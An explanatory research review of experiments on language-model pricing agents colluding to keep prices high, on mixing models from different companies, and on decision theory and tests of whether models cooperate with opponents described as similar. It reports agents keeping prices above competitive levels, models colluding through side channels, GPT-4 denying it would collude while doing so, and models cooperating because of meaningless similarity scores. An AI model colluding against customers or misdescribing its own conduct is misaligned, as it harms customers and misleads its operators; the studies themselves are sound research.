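Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price, as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues saw almost no change in prices when they told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the first result, because the instruction may not have made the agents much less patient. Even an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers earlier profit.

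The price rise was 22% when both sellers were patient and 10% when one was less patient. Keppo and colleagues take this as evidence that differences between sellers disrupt collusion. But 10% is about halfway between the results for two patient sellers and two short-sighted ones, so the lower price could simply be due to having one fewer patient seller.

A patient seller can also raise prices without threatening anyone, because its short-sighted rival will charge somewhat more in response, as in Fershtman and Judd's model of price competition. In this market, a patient seller that understands this does best by charging about $1.64, and the rival then charges about $1.55. In an example run, the agents settled at $1.65 and $1.60, so most of the 10% may be due to this kind of price leadership. It benefits the follower more than the leader, since at $1.64 and $1.55 the short-sighted seller would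 earn about a quarter more than the patient one.

The price drop under unequal data could also come from having less information rather than from the inequality, because Keppo and colleagues didn't test two agents that were both unable to see each other's prices. An experiment by Bichler and colleagues supports this explanation, since hiding rivals' prices from both agents roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level.

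The 3% figure for five sellers makes them look more competitive than they were. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.31 for five, so their price of $1.51 was about 15% above it. That $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each run's final round, and the five agents' prices never settled. Three sellers reached $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three, but it's also a round number, which may have made it easier to agree on.

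The price was almost the same when the sellers used models of different sizes, but the agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Both models came from the DeepSeek family, so this doesn't show what happens when sellers use models from different companies.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged $2.31, and the price fell to $2.00 when one was short-sighted. The lower price is better for both customers and sellers. At $2.31, which is far above the monopoly price of $1.93, the sellers would earn only slightly more than in competition, whereas at $2.00 they would earn almost the full monopoly profit.

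### Mixing models from different companies

Lee tested this in the four-seller market, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. There were 11 combinations: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four. Each ran 20 times for 200 rounds. These are the average shares of the possible gain from collusion, with single-model markets on the diagonal:

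| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 92% | 73% | 35% |
| **Claude** | | 79% | 33% | −4% |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 24% | −11% |
| **GPT** | | | | −15% |

The market with all four models reached 2%. The result for GPT alone was negative because its agents priced too high, not because they competed hard. They charged $2.62 on average, which drove away so many customers that they earned less than they would have in competition.

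Single-model markets averaged 40% and mixed ones 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models seemed to matter more. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the result from 24% to 73%, while adding Claude raised it only to 33%, even though Claude alone colluded at least as well as Gemini alone. Lee's evidence for the individual mixtures is fairly weak, because no effect remains statistically significant on the main test after allowing for the number of mixtures compared. The most reliable mixture result is the low one for all four models together.

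Opening prices may explain the pattern. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then the Gemini and Claude agents mostly stopped changing theirs. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price never came down from $3.00. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned in competition, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A threat of punishment can't explain this, since every seller would have gained from lower prices. It looks much more like the failure to experiment that critics suspected in Q-learning.

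### Who profits from a high price

When Gemini and DeepSeek agents sold in the same market, the DeepSeek agents charged less and earned more. Gemini's agents charged $1.85 and got 59% of the possible gain, while DeepSeek's charged $1.79 and got 87%. DeepSeek's agents got only 24% when they competed just with each other, so a firm can profit from its rival's choice of model.

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there. Lee connects the results to an older theory of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price up and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less.

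The gap persisted because the leader seldom responded to being undercut. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini agent lowered its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and a Claude agent only 18%, whereas a grim-trigger player would have responded every time.

Keppo and colleagues also describe a leader and a follower, but in their case the leader ended up taking extra customers. In their example with two model sizes, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually moved toward that price. The larger model, which they still call the leader, then dropped to about $1.75, just below the smaller one's $1.80. This was only one run, so it doesn't show that larger models usually avoid the leader's loss.

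Both studies found that sellers with different models can keep prices high, and that one unpredictable participant can keep prices from stabilizing. In Lee's experiment, that participant was GPT. Prices stabilized in only 11 of the 100 runs that included it, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, it was a Q-learning program, which never reached a stable price with a language-model agent.

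The two studies differ more on the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, while Lee's four-seller markets reached 79% of the possible gain with Claude and 72% with Gemini. Keppo's four sellers still reached 57% on the same scale, so the disagreement is smaller than that conclusion suggests. Lee's DeepSeek agents reached only 24%, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as a fourth seller.

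Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, while Keppo's agents reasoned before each decision. A model that reasoned more might avoid the terrible price of $3.00, and it might also undercut more or collude better. Lee expects the ranking of models to change quickly, and the companies' best models may behave differently from these.

### Dividing the market instead of raising prices

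Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a *Cournot* market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more each firm specialised in one product, and one firm dominated each product, than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

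Pairs of agents using the same model scored 2.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.93 with GPT-5 Mini and 3.20 with Grok-4 Fast. The three mixed pairs scored 2.93, 3.13 and 3.60. These scores show no sign that using different models prevents collusion. However, the score measures who makes what, not how much customers pay, so it isn't directly comparable with the pricing results.

### One model, different set-ups

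Two sellers can use the same model and behave very differently. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one, the agent set a price each round after seeing the full history, including its rival's prices. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds, and set the probability of a program picking each price.

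Customers kept 15% of the total surplus when both sellers used the full history and 95% when both used summaries. Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggest that the difference in information caused this gap. Prices stayed high when the agents set odds for different prices instead of choosing a single price, but fell substantially when they saw only summaries or couldn't see their rival's prices.

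Mixing the two set-ups didn't guarantee low prices. In one run, an agent with the full history kept its price at the maximum. Its rival, which saw summaries that included competitors' prices, matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged slightly less otherwise. The rival earned 66% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Both agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so even sellers using the same model can end up as leader and follower.

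Bichler and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.6 Terra reasoned. Without reasoning, two agents with different views of the history charged the maximum and split the profit equally. With moderate reasoning, prices stayed high, but one agent took 96% of the profit. They ran each of these markets only once, so another run might have a different winner.

### Telling agents not to collude

A seller can't rely on a model's assurance that it won't collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, but the same model had set prices above the competitive level in their experiment.

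Explicit bans have had mixed results. In the Cournot market, a written ban on collusion barely lowered the average score, from 3.10 to 3.02. A monitoring program that could fine or suspend firms reduced it to 1.82. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level, and that deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level.

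GPT-5-mini reacted far more strongly to a ban on collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient agents to avoid colluding, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost and 29% below the competitive price. Few firms would want an agent that gives up nearly all its profit, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little incentive to include such an instruction anyway.

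Agents that can talk to each other may collude more readily than the ones in these experiments. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Evidence from petrol stations

Language models have only recently started to set real prices. Fish and colleagues list the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the marketplace Xianyu among the adopters. There isn't yet enough public data to measure the effect, so the best field evidence comes from older pricing software.

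Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Their main finding, according to Lee, was that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that one program can't keep prices high unless its rival does too.

Keppo and colleagues suggest the finding may also mean that sellers need similar algorithms. But it comes from comparing pairs of stations where both had software with pairs where only one did. It doesn't show whether pairs with the same software differ from pairs with different software. The stations might only have needed to watch each other and react quickly, which two unrelated programs could also do. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices can rise for all sellers even when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

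## What does theory predict when opposing agents share a model?

When two opposing agents share a model, neither has the better model, and each can use its own to predict the other. If the agents also face the same decision, they tend to make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives the agents a reason to cooperate. Agents that do cooperate for this reason can avoid deadlock when they haggle, but if they work for rival sellers, they can also keep prices high without threatening each other.

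### How alike are two agents with the same model?

Two agents that run on the same model can behave very differently. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, but one had instructions to be ruthless and another to put rapport above everything.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that an exact copy would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Exact copies have the same probability of making each choice, but they can still act differently in a particular encounter because models usually generate words partly at random.

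A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can't be exact copies, since one has instructions to buy and the other to sell. Two rival shops that install the same pricing agent with its default settings come much closer to running exact copies.

Agents can also behave alike without sharing a model, so knowing whether two agents use the same model only roughly indicates how alike they are. Companies train their models on overlapping data, and Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors and strategic choices in models from different companies.

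### Equal skill, prediction and correlated choices

Sharing a model removes the kind of advantage that Opus had over Haiku in *Project Deal*. The split can still be uneven, because a model can be better in one role than in the other. When Qwen3-Max played both sides of the supply game, for example, the buyer got 91% of the surplus.

A shared model also helps each side predict the other. The bicycle's seller could give the model a plausible buyer's prompt, try an opening price of $95 on it a hundred times, and see how it responds. During a negotiation, an agent can make a rougher prediction by considering what it would do in the other side's place.

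Good predictions don't necessarily lead to cooperation. For example, in *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes asking 20 friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, without consulting anyone. He matched each friend's choice against the other 19, using the payoffs from the two shops' Prisoner's Dilemma in dollars. Each friend would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected.

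One of the friends, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting, so he defected. His estimate was good, since six people did cooperate. But he would have defected on any estimate, because defecting earns more whatever the others do.

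Buresh used his own mind to predict the others, but treated his final choice as independent of theirs. Two choices are *correlated* if you can learn something about one from the other, even if neither influences the other. In Hofstadter's example, two schoolchildren in different states divide 507 by 13. A child who gets 39 can be confident that the other will too, because they are doing the same calculation. Similarly, when copies of an agent face the same decision, each can learn something about the others' choices from its own.

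### What a shared model doesn't reveal

A shared model doesn't reveal the other side's instructions or private information. Suppose the bicycle's seller learns from practice runs that a buyer with a $100 limit will usually pay $85, while one with a $70 limit walks away. The seller still doesn't know which limit this buyer has, or whether the buyer's principal wrote "be friendly" or "never be the first to move".

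Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model incomplete knowledge of an opponent's program as *partial transparency*. Each agent receives a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability for each program the opponent might be running. If the agent learns that they share a model family, it can rule out some of these programs. If it learns the exact program, only one remains, and if it learns nothing, the two play the ordinary game.

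An agent may also be wrong about sharing a model with its opponent. If agents are known to be more lenient with copies of themselves, an opponent has a good reason to pretend to be a copy. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fake similarity scores to manipulate agents.

### Should an agent cooperate with its copy?

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. *Causal decision theory* recommends the choice with the best effects. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the choice with the highest expected payoff given that the agent makes it, taking into account what that choice indicates about the copy.

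The best argument for defecting is that the agent can't affect its copy's choice and earns more by defecting whatever the copy chooses. David Lewis (1979) held in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that defecting is rational no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

The best argument for cooperating is that an exact copy will almost certainly do the same thing, so the payoffs of 5 and 0, for making different choices, are very unlikely. That leaves 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they know that they all reason alike and take this into account when they choose. Each can then consider which choice would be best if everyone made it.

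Hofstadter applied this even to a player whose opponents have already sealed their answers in envelopes. Defecting can't change those answers, but if sound reasoning leads this player to defect, it has already led the others to defect too. Leslie (1991) imagines a person with a perfect double in another part of the universe. Throwing a stone doesn't cause the double to throw one, but Leslie says it "quasi-causes" the double's throw, meaning that it guarantees the throw just as well as a cause would.

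Both sides agree on the facts. Lewis accepted that people who cooperate with like-minded partners can justifiably expect those partners to cooperate too. He denied that this is a reason to cooperate, because the partner would make the same choice either way. So running more games and comparing the payoffs can't settle the dispute.

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when the agents are not perfect copies. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its opponent will choose as it does, whichever choice it makes. If it cooperates, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. If it defects, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.40. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. In Lewis's example, each player can take $1,000, and gets $1 million only if the other player declines to take theirs.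 With those payoffs, the two theories disagree whenever the chance of a match is above 50.05%.

Another weakness of superrationality is that it assumes everyone will reach the same conclusion. Hofstadter expected most of his friends to cooperate, but 14 of the 20 defected. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. AI agents could in principle meet the assumption much better than Hofstadter's friends did, since they can run on the same network.

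Whether theory recommends cooperation also depends on who is choosing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many decision theorists defend defecting against a perfect copy, but argues that someone who writes an agent to play against its own copy should make it cooperate. Even a causal decision theorist can agree, because the designer's choice affects both copies. An AI company whose model serves both sides is in the designer's position, but a principal who writes one agent's prompt is not, because changing that prompt doesn't change the other agent.

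*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a third approach, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Like evidential decision theory, it recommends cooperating with an exact copy. But it gives no weight to correlations from other sources, such as a habit two agents happen to share.

### From strangers to exact copies

Most pairs of agents fall somewhere between strangers and exact copies. For these cases, Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium*, which applies to games that are the same from every player's point of view. In a two-player game, *b* is the probability that if one agent changed its strategy, the other would make the same change. A strategy that both agents follow is a similarity equilibrium if neither could gain by switching to a different one, given that the other agent would make the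 same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy.

At *b* = 0, the other side never follows an agent's change of strategy, so the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1, the other side always follows, so the agents use the shared strategy that earns each of them the most.

The two shops' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show what happens in between. If one agent cooperates with probability *y* and the other with probability *q*, the first earns on average:

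3*yq* + 5(1 − *y*)*q* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *y* − *yq*

Suppose both agents always defect and earn 1 each. One of them considers cooperating with probability *y*. The other follows with probability *b*, so its overall chance of cooperating is *q* = *by*. Substituting this gives an average payoff of:

1 + (4*b* − 1)*y* − *by*²

If *b* is at most 1/4, this payoff is never above 1, so an agent gains nothing by switching. If *b* is higher, a small enough *y* raises the payoff above 1, because the *y*² term becomes negligible. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium only if the similarity is at most 1/4.

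Mutual defection breaks down at a lower similarity when agents can randomise. At a similarity of 0.3, switching to certain cooperation would earn 3 × 0.3 = 0.90, less than the 1 earned from mutual defection, but cooperating a third of the time would earn about 1.03. If agents could only switch completely, mutual defection would last until similarity reached 1/3.

Now suppose both agents always cooperate and earn 3 each. If one considers defecting with probability *z*, the other's chance of defecting is *bz*, and the first agent's average payoff is:

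3 + (2 − 3*b*)*z* − *bz*²

By the same reasoning, an agent never gains by switching when *b* is from 2/3 to 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that range. If agents could only switch completely, the range would start at 1/2.

When the similarity *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the only similarity equilibrium is for each agent to cooperate with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*). At a similarity of 1/2, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and earns about 2.56 on average.

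There are two thresholds because defecting gains 2 against an agent that cooperates but only 1 against one that defects. In Kundu and colleagues' main Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always gains 1, so there is a single threshold at 1/2. The threshold falls if cooperation is worth more, and is 1/10 with payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0.

The number *b* is hard to measure because two agents' choices can match even if neither would follow the other's change of strategy. Two agents that always defect, for example, match every time. A similarity score of 95% on a set of test questions therefore doesn't mean that *b* is 0.95.

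Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how language models reason, and don't try to settle whether ideal agents should reason this way. A causal decision theorist would defect however similar the other agent was. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival concept, the *embedded equilibrium*. Its agents are uncertain about their own decision procedure, work out for themselves whether a partner behaves similarly, and treat their own deliberation as evidence about what that partner will do.

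### Agents that can read each other's code

Two agents can also cooperate without evidential reasoning, by reading each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

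A player's choice of program affects what the other program does, whereas with similarity alone, an agent that changes its mind has no effect on its copy. A principal who secretly swaps in a program that defects will cause the other side to defect too. Lewis's argument for defecting therefore doesn't apply, and even a causal decision theorist can submit the cooperative program.

Requiring identical code is very fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to make the two defect against each other. Researchers have found at least two ways around this:

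- A program can look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperate only if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that programs built on such proofs can cooperate without having identical code, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. It may seem that two of them would wait for each other forever, but as Duclaux and colleagues recount, one program of this kind does cooperate with its own copy if it can search through long enough proofs.
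- A program can simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. Two such programs would simulate each other endlessly, so each simply cooperates with some small probability instead of running the simulation. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If the probability is 5%, a program that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 against it, compared with 3 for cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three or more players, each simulation can start several others, so the number of simulations can grow out of control.

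Tennenholtz proved that, with suitable programs, any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't predict a particular deal. In the bicycle sale, it allows every price from $60 to $100.

Reading an AI agent's code is also much harder than reading a short program. A model that took another model's weights as input would have to process something at least as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) therefore proposes showing each agent only a number measuring how different the two agents' strategies are. In one example, each principal picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates only if the difference it sees is below that threshold. The agents see the true difference plus a random error between 0 and 1.

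If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Its agent now cooperates 80% of the time, but because the two strategies now differ, the other agent cooperates only 90% of the time. With the payoffs in that example, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the principal's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.90. Here too, the principal's choice affects what the other agent does, so even a causal decision theorist would keep the threshold at 1.

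Someone trustworthy has to supply the number. A marketplace that runs both agents could do this, and could compare their instructions without revealing either side's reservation price to the other.

### What similarity can do for haggling

In the game between tough and soft agents, two soft agents get 5 each, a tough agent gets 8 from a soft one and leaves it 2, and two tough agents get nothing. Now suppose that the agents themselves decide whether to be tough, and that each expects the other to follow its change of strategy with probability *b*. The definition of a similarity equilibrium then gives:

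Probability of being tough = 3(1 − *b*) / (5(1 + *b*))

| Similarity | Each agent is tough | Talks fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 3.20 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 13% | 4.35 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | 4.80 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 1% | 4.96 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

Even moderate similarity prevents most of the deadlocks, which saves surplus the agents would otherwise have lost. But the two sides have only 10 to share, so their average payoff can't go above 5, and once a deal is certain, similarity can't give both of them a larger share.

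Similarity can also help them choose a price. Suppose each side demands a share of the bicycle's $40 surplus, and they trade only if the demands add up to no more than 100%. As with the secretly written prices, many splits are Nash equilibria. But exact copies would demand the same share, and the largest share both can have is 50%, so they would trade at $80. This works because the two sides' positions are symmetric. If one side is more patient or has a better outside option, it's no longer clear what counts as the same demand.

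Agents that expect to settle at $80 can also save time by agreeing on that price immediately. With discount factors of 0.9, each side's $20 is worth only $14.58 if they agree in the fourth round instead of the first. But sharing a model isn't enough to produce a quick agreement. In the supply game, agents that shared a model took more than twice as long to agree as theory predicts.

Agents that share a model could even make some of the deals that private information would otherwise prevent. In the sealed-price game with limits between $0 and $100, both sides exaggerate in equilibrium, and each gains about $7.03 on average. If both named their true limits, every worthwhile trade would happen and each would gain $8.33 on average. So an agent has a reason to be honest if it expects its counterpart to exaggerate exactly as much as it does. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this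 out, because it assumes that each side takes the other's strategy as given.

This reason can disappear once an agent knows its own limit. A seller with a limit of $0 gains about $28 on average if both sides exaggerate and $25 if both are honest, so it would prefer that both keep exaggerating. It still finds a buyer most of the time when it exaggerates, and it gets a better price.

### When copies need different roles

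Acting alike is a disadvantage when the agents need to do different things. Suppose two buyers' agents are exact copies, two equally good bicycles are for sale, and both buyers miss out if their agents pursue the same one. The best the copies can do is choose at random, and they will still pick the same bicycle half the time.

Coordination gets harder with more players. Hofstadter imagined a billion-dollar prize that goes to one of 20 people if exactly one of them claims it, and to nobody otherwise. If all 20 are superrational, the best shared strategy is for each to claim it with probability 1/20. Exactly one person then claims it about 38% of the time, so usually nobody wins the prize.

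Language models can have the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that when copies of the same model had to choose different actions, several small models came close to the worst possible result, although two leading models did well.

Labels can solve the problem. Tennenholtz's general result uses a program that contains instructions for every player, and each copy looks up its own player number to find its part. Haggling agents have the labels "buyer" and "seller", so a shared rule such as "the seller names the first price" is enough to give them different roles. Agents for two buyers have no labels that distinguish them unless the marketplace assigns some.

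### When sellers' agents cooperate

For rival sellers, mutual cooperation means high prices. In the repeated game described earlier, two shops need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep prices high, because each must care enough about later punishment not to cut its price. Agents that reason from their similarity can keep prices high even in a single round. With the same payoffs, a similarity of 2/3 is enough.

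Kundu and colleagues also analyse a game in which two sellers each name a price of $2, $3, $4 or $5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns that same lower price minus $2. In the ordinary game, each seller wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so both charging $2 is the only Nash equilibrium in which they follow the same strategy.

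Suppose both charge $5 and one considers dropping to $4. It earns $6 if its rival stays at $5 and $4 if its rival drops too, so it earns 6 − 2*b* on average. Undercutting isn't profitable if *b* is at least 1/2. When *b* is above 2/3, both charging $5 is the only similarity equilibrium. When *b* is below 2/5, both charge $2, and between 2/5 and 1/2 the game has no similarity equilibrium.

In the GPT-4 pricing experiment, the agents reached high prices without being told that their rival was an AI. Agents that knew they shared a model would have an additional reason not to undercut each other, at their customers' expense. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

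Duclaux and colleagues treat what agents can learn about each other as something a designer can control. A marketplace could therefore tell a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that they run on the same model, to help them avoid deadlock. It could also keep rival sellers' agents from learning that they share a model, though they might still guess, especially if only a few models are in common use.

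## How do language models treat opponents that resemble them?

Most recent language models defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but many cooperate if the prompt says the other player reasons much as they do. Their written reasoning suggests they do this for their own gain, not out of loyalty to a copy. The effect depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, and some models cooperate because of a meaningless similarity score. All of this evidence comes from simple games with fixed payoffs, so how two agents would haggle is still an open question.

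### Putting a similarity score in the prompt

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without extended reasoning. Kundu and colleagues, using payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, found the same in eight of the nine models they tested. The exception, GPT-4o, is an older model that chose more or less at random.

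The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt with a score, such as 70%, for how similar the two agents were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. The prompt also said that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points, and that the other agent could see the same information. At this stage the researchers made up the scores, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model made every decision ten times.

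Kundu and colleagues dropped an earlier version of the prompt, which said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", because the models interpreted it in at least three different ways. Some thought it referred to style or values, for example, and others to the chance that the two answers would be correlated.

With the final wording, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. All six reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

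Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o continued to choose at random and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Ten samples are too few to trust the exact figure of 70%, but the drop to zero is too large to be due to chance.

### The reasons the models give

Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising the agent's own payoff was an important justification for every model in every setting, while maximising the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Hofstadter's superrational argument became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. So the models mostly presented cooperation as the selfish choice. But as Long and Teplica (2025) point out in *The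 AI in the Mirror*, written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drives a model's choice.

Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would defect otherwise. Under this assumption, at a score of 60%, cooperating earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 on average and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is better at any score above 50%.

In a few cases, models instead assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did. At a score of 60%, cooperating still earns 1.20, but defecting now earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.80, and the break-even score rises to 75%. Some models may not have fully cooperated until well above 50% because they mixed these two assumptions.

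GPT-5.4 mini rejected this kind of calculation. Even at 100%, it argued that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that both players would realise this and defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same argument at 100%, which may explain its strange fall in cooperation. Players who are more alike can be more certain that the other will also find the textbook answer. Hofstadter's friend Buresh defected for a similar reason.

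Gemini still cooperated with similar opponents when it reasoned more. At the highest of four reasoning settings, it switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at about 50% similarity, the point where the similarity equilibrium changes. With less reasoning, the switch was more gradual.

There is also some evidence that models become more sympathetic to evidential decision theory as they improve. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found this using a set of questions about problems like Lewis's, where one choice is evidence about another. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The trend can be reconciled with earlier studies, cited by Tewolde and colleagues, in which models that reason better cooperated less. An agent can be quicker to defect against a stranger and more willing to cooperate with a copy, since it may see both as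 ways to maximise its own payoff.

### Other payoffs, wordings and games

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change the break-even score, and it made no real difference to the models. Making cooperation more valuable should lower the break-even score, to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Three of the five models that Kundu and colleagues used for these tests responded roughly as predicted. GPT-5.4 mini still always defected. These are the results for the other four:

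| Model | When cooperation is worth more | When the prompt gives a difference instead of a similarity | With three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nearly always cooperates from scores of 10–30% | Little change | Cooperates at high rates from 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nearly always cooperates from scores of 10–30% | Cooperates slightly less | Cooperates at most 42% of the time |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nearly always cooperates from scores of 10–30% | Cooperates only if "0% different" | Cooperates only at 100%, and at most 42% of the time |
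| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates more at lower scores, but still stops at very high ones | Always defects | Always defects |

Being 10% different is the same as being 90% similar, so the third column shows only the effect of wording. Gemma and Claude responded strongly to the wording.

In the three-player game, each player decides whether to pay one point into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. Kundu and colleagues' own theory puts the break-even similarity score at 50%, the same as for two players, so the models' reluctance to pay departs from the theory. The researchers suggest that cooperation is harder with three players because, at a similarity of 50%, both of the others will follow only a quarter of the time. But a player who pays in also benefits if just one of them follows.

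The game in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5 is more relevant to commerce. Gemini and DeepSeek behaved much as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They undercut less often as the score rose, although DeepSeek mostly undercut at exactly 100%. Gemma cooperated only at 100%, and then about 60% of the time. The score made no difference to GPT-5.4 mini, which named the lowest price 50–70% of the time. Some models will therefore keep prices high in a single round, with no threat of punishment, because they are told that their rival thinks as they do.

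Chicken is closer to haggling, and it is the kind of game that principals play when they choose between tough and soft agents. In the researchers' version, two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. If they crash, each loses 10 points, while a driver who swerves alone loses 1. Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium. Almost any score, high or low, made most of them swerve every time.

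A score of 0% had the opposite effect on Gemma, which never swerved. Its reasoning was that a completely different driver would make the opposite choice, so going straight was safe. Two Gemma agents with that score would crash every time.

### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it's evidence about how the other player will behave in this game. To test whether models consider this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score came from, varying the source. Some sources were relevant, such as the players' past choices in the same experiment. Others were tests of personality, moral judgement or expert knowledge. Two were pure noise, because the score supposedly compared coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent.

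The source of the similarity score made little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider its relevance. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the coin tosses and die rolls as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude cooperated based on random numbers. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

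Naming a source also removed Claude's strange drop in cooperation. Claude now cooperated more as the score rose, and its cooperation rates were generally high from 60% onwards. Changing the wording took Claude from never cooperating with a near-copy to usually doing so, so neither result reliably predicts how it would behave in a product.

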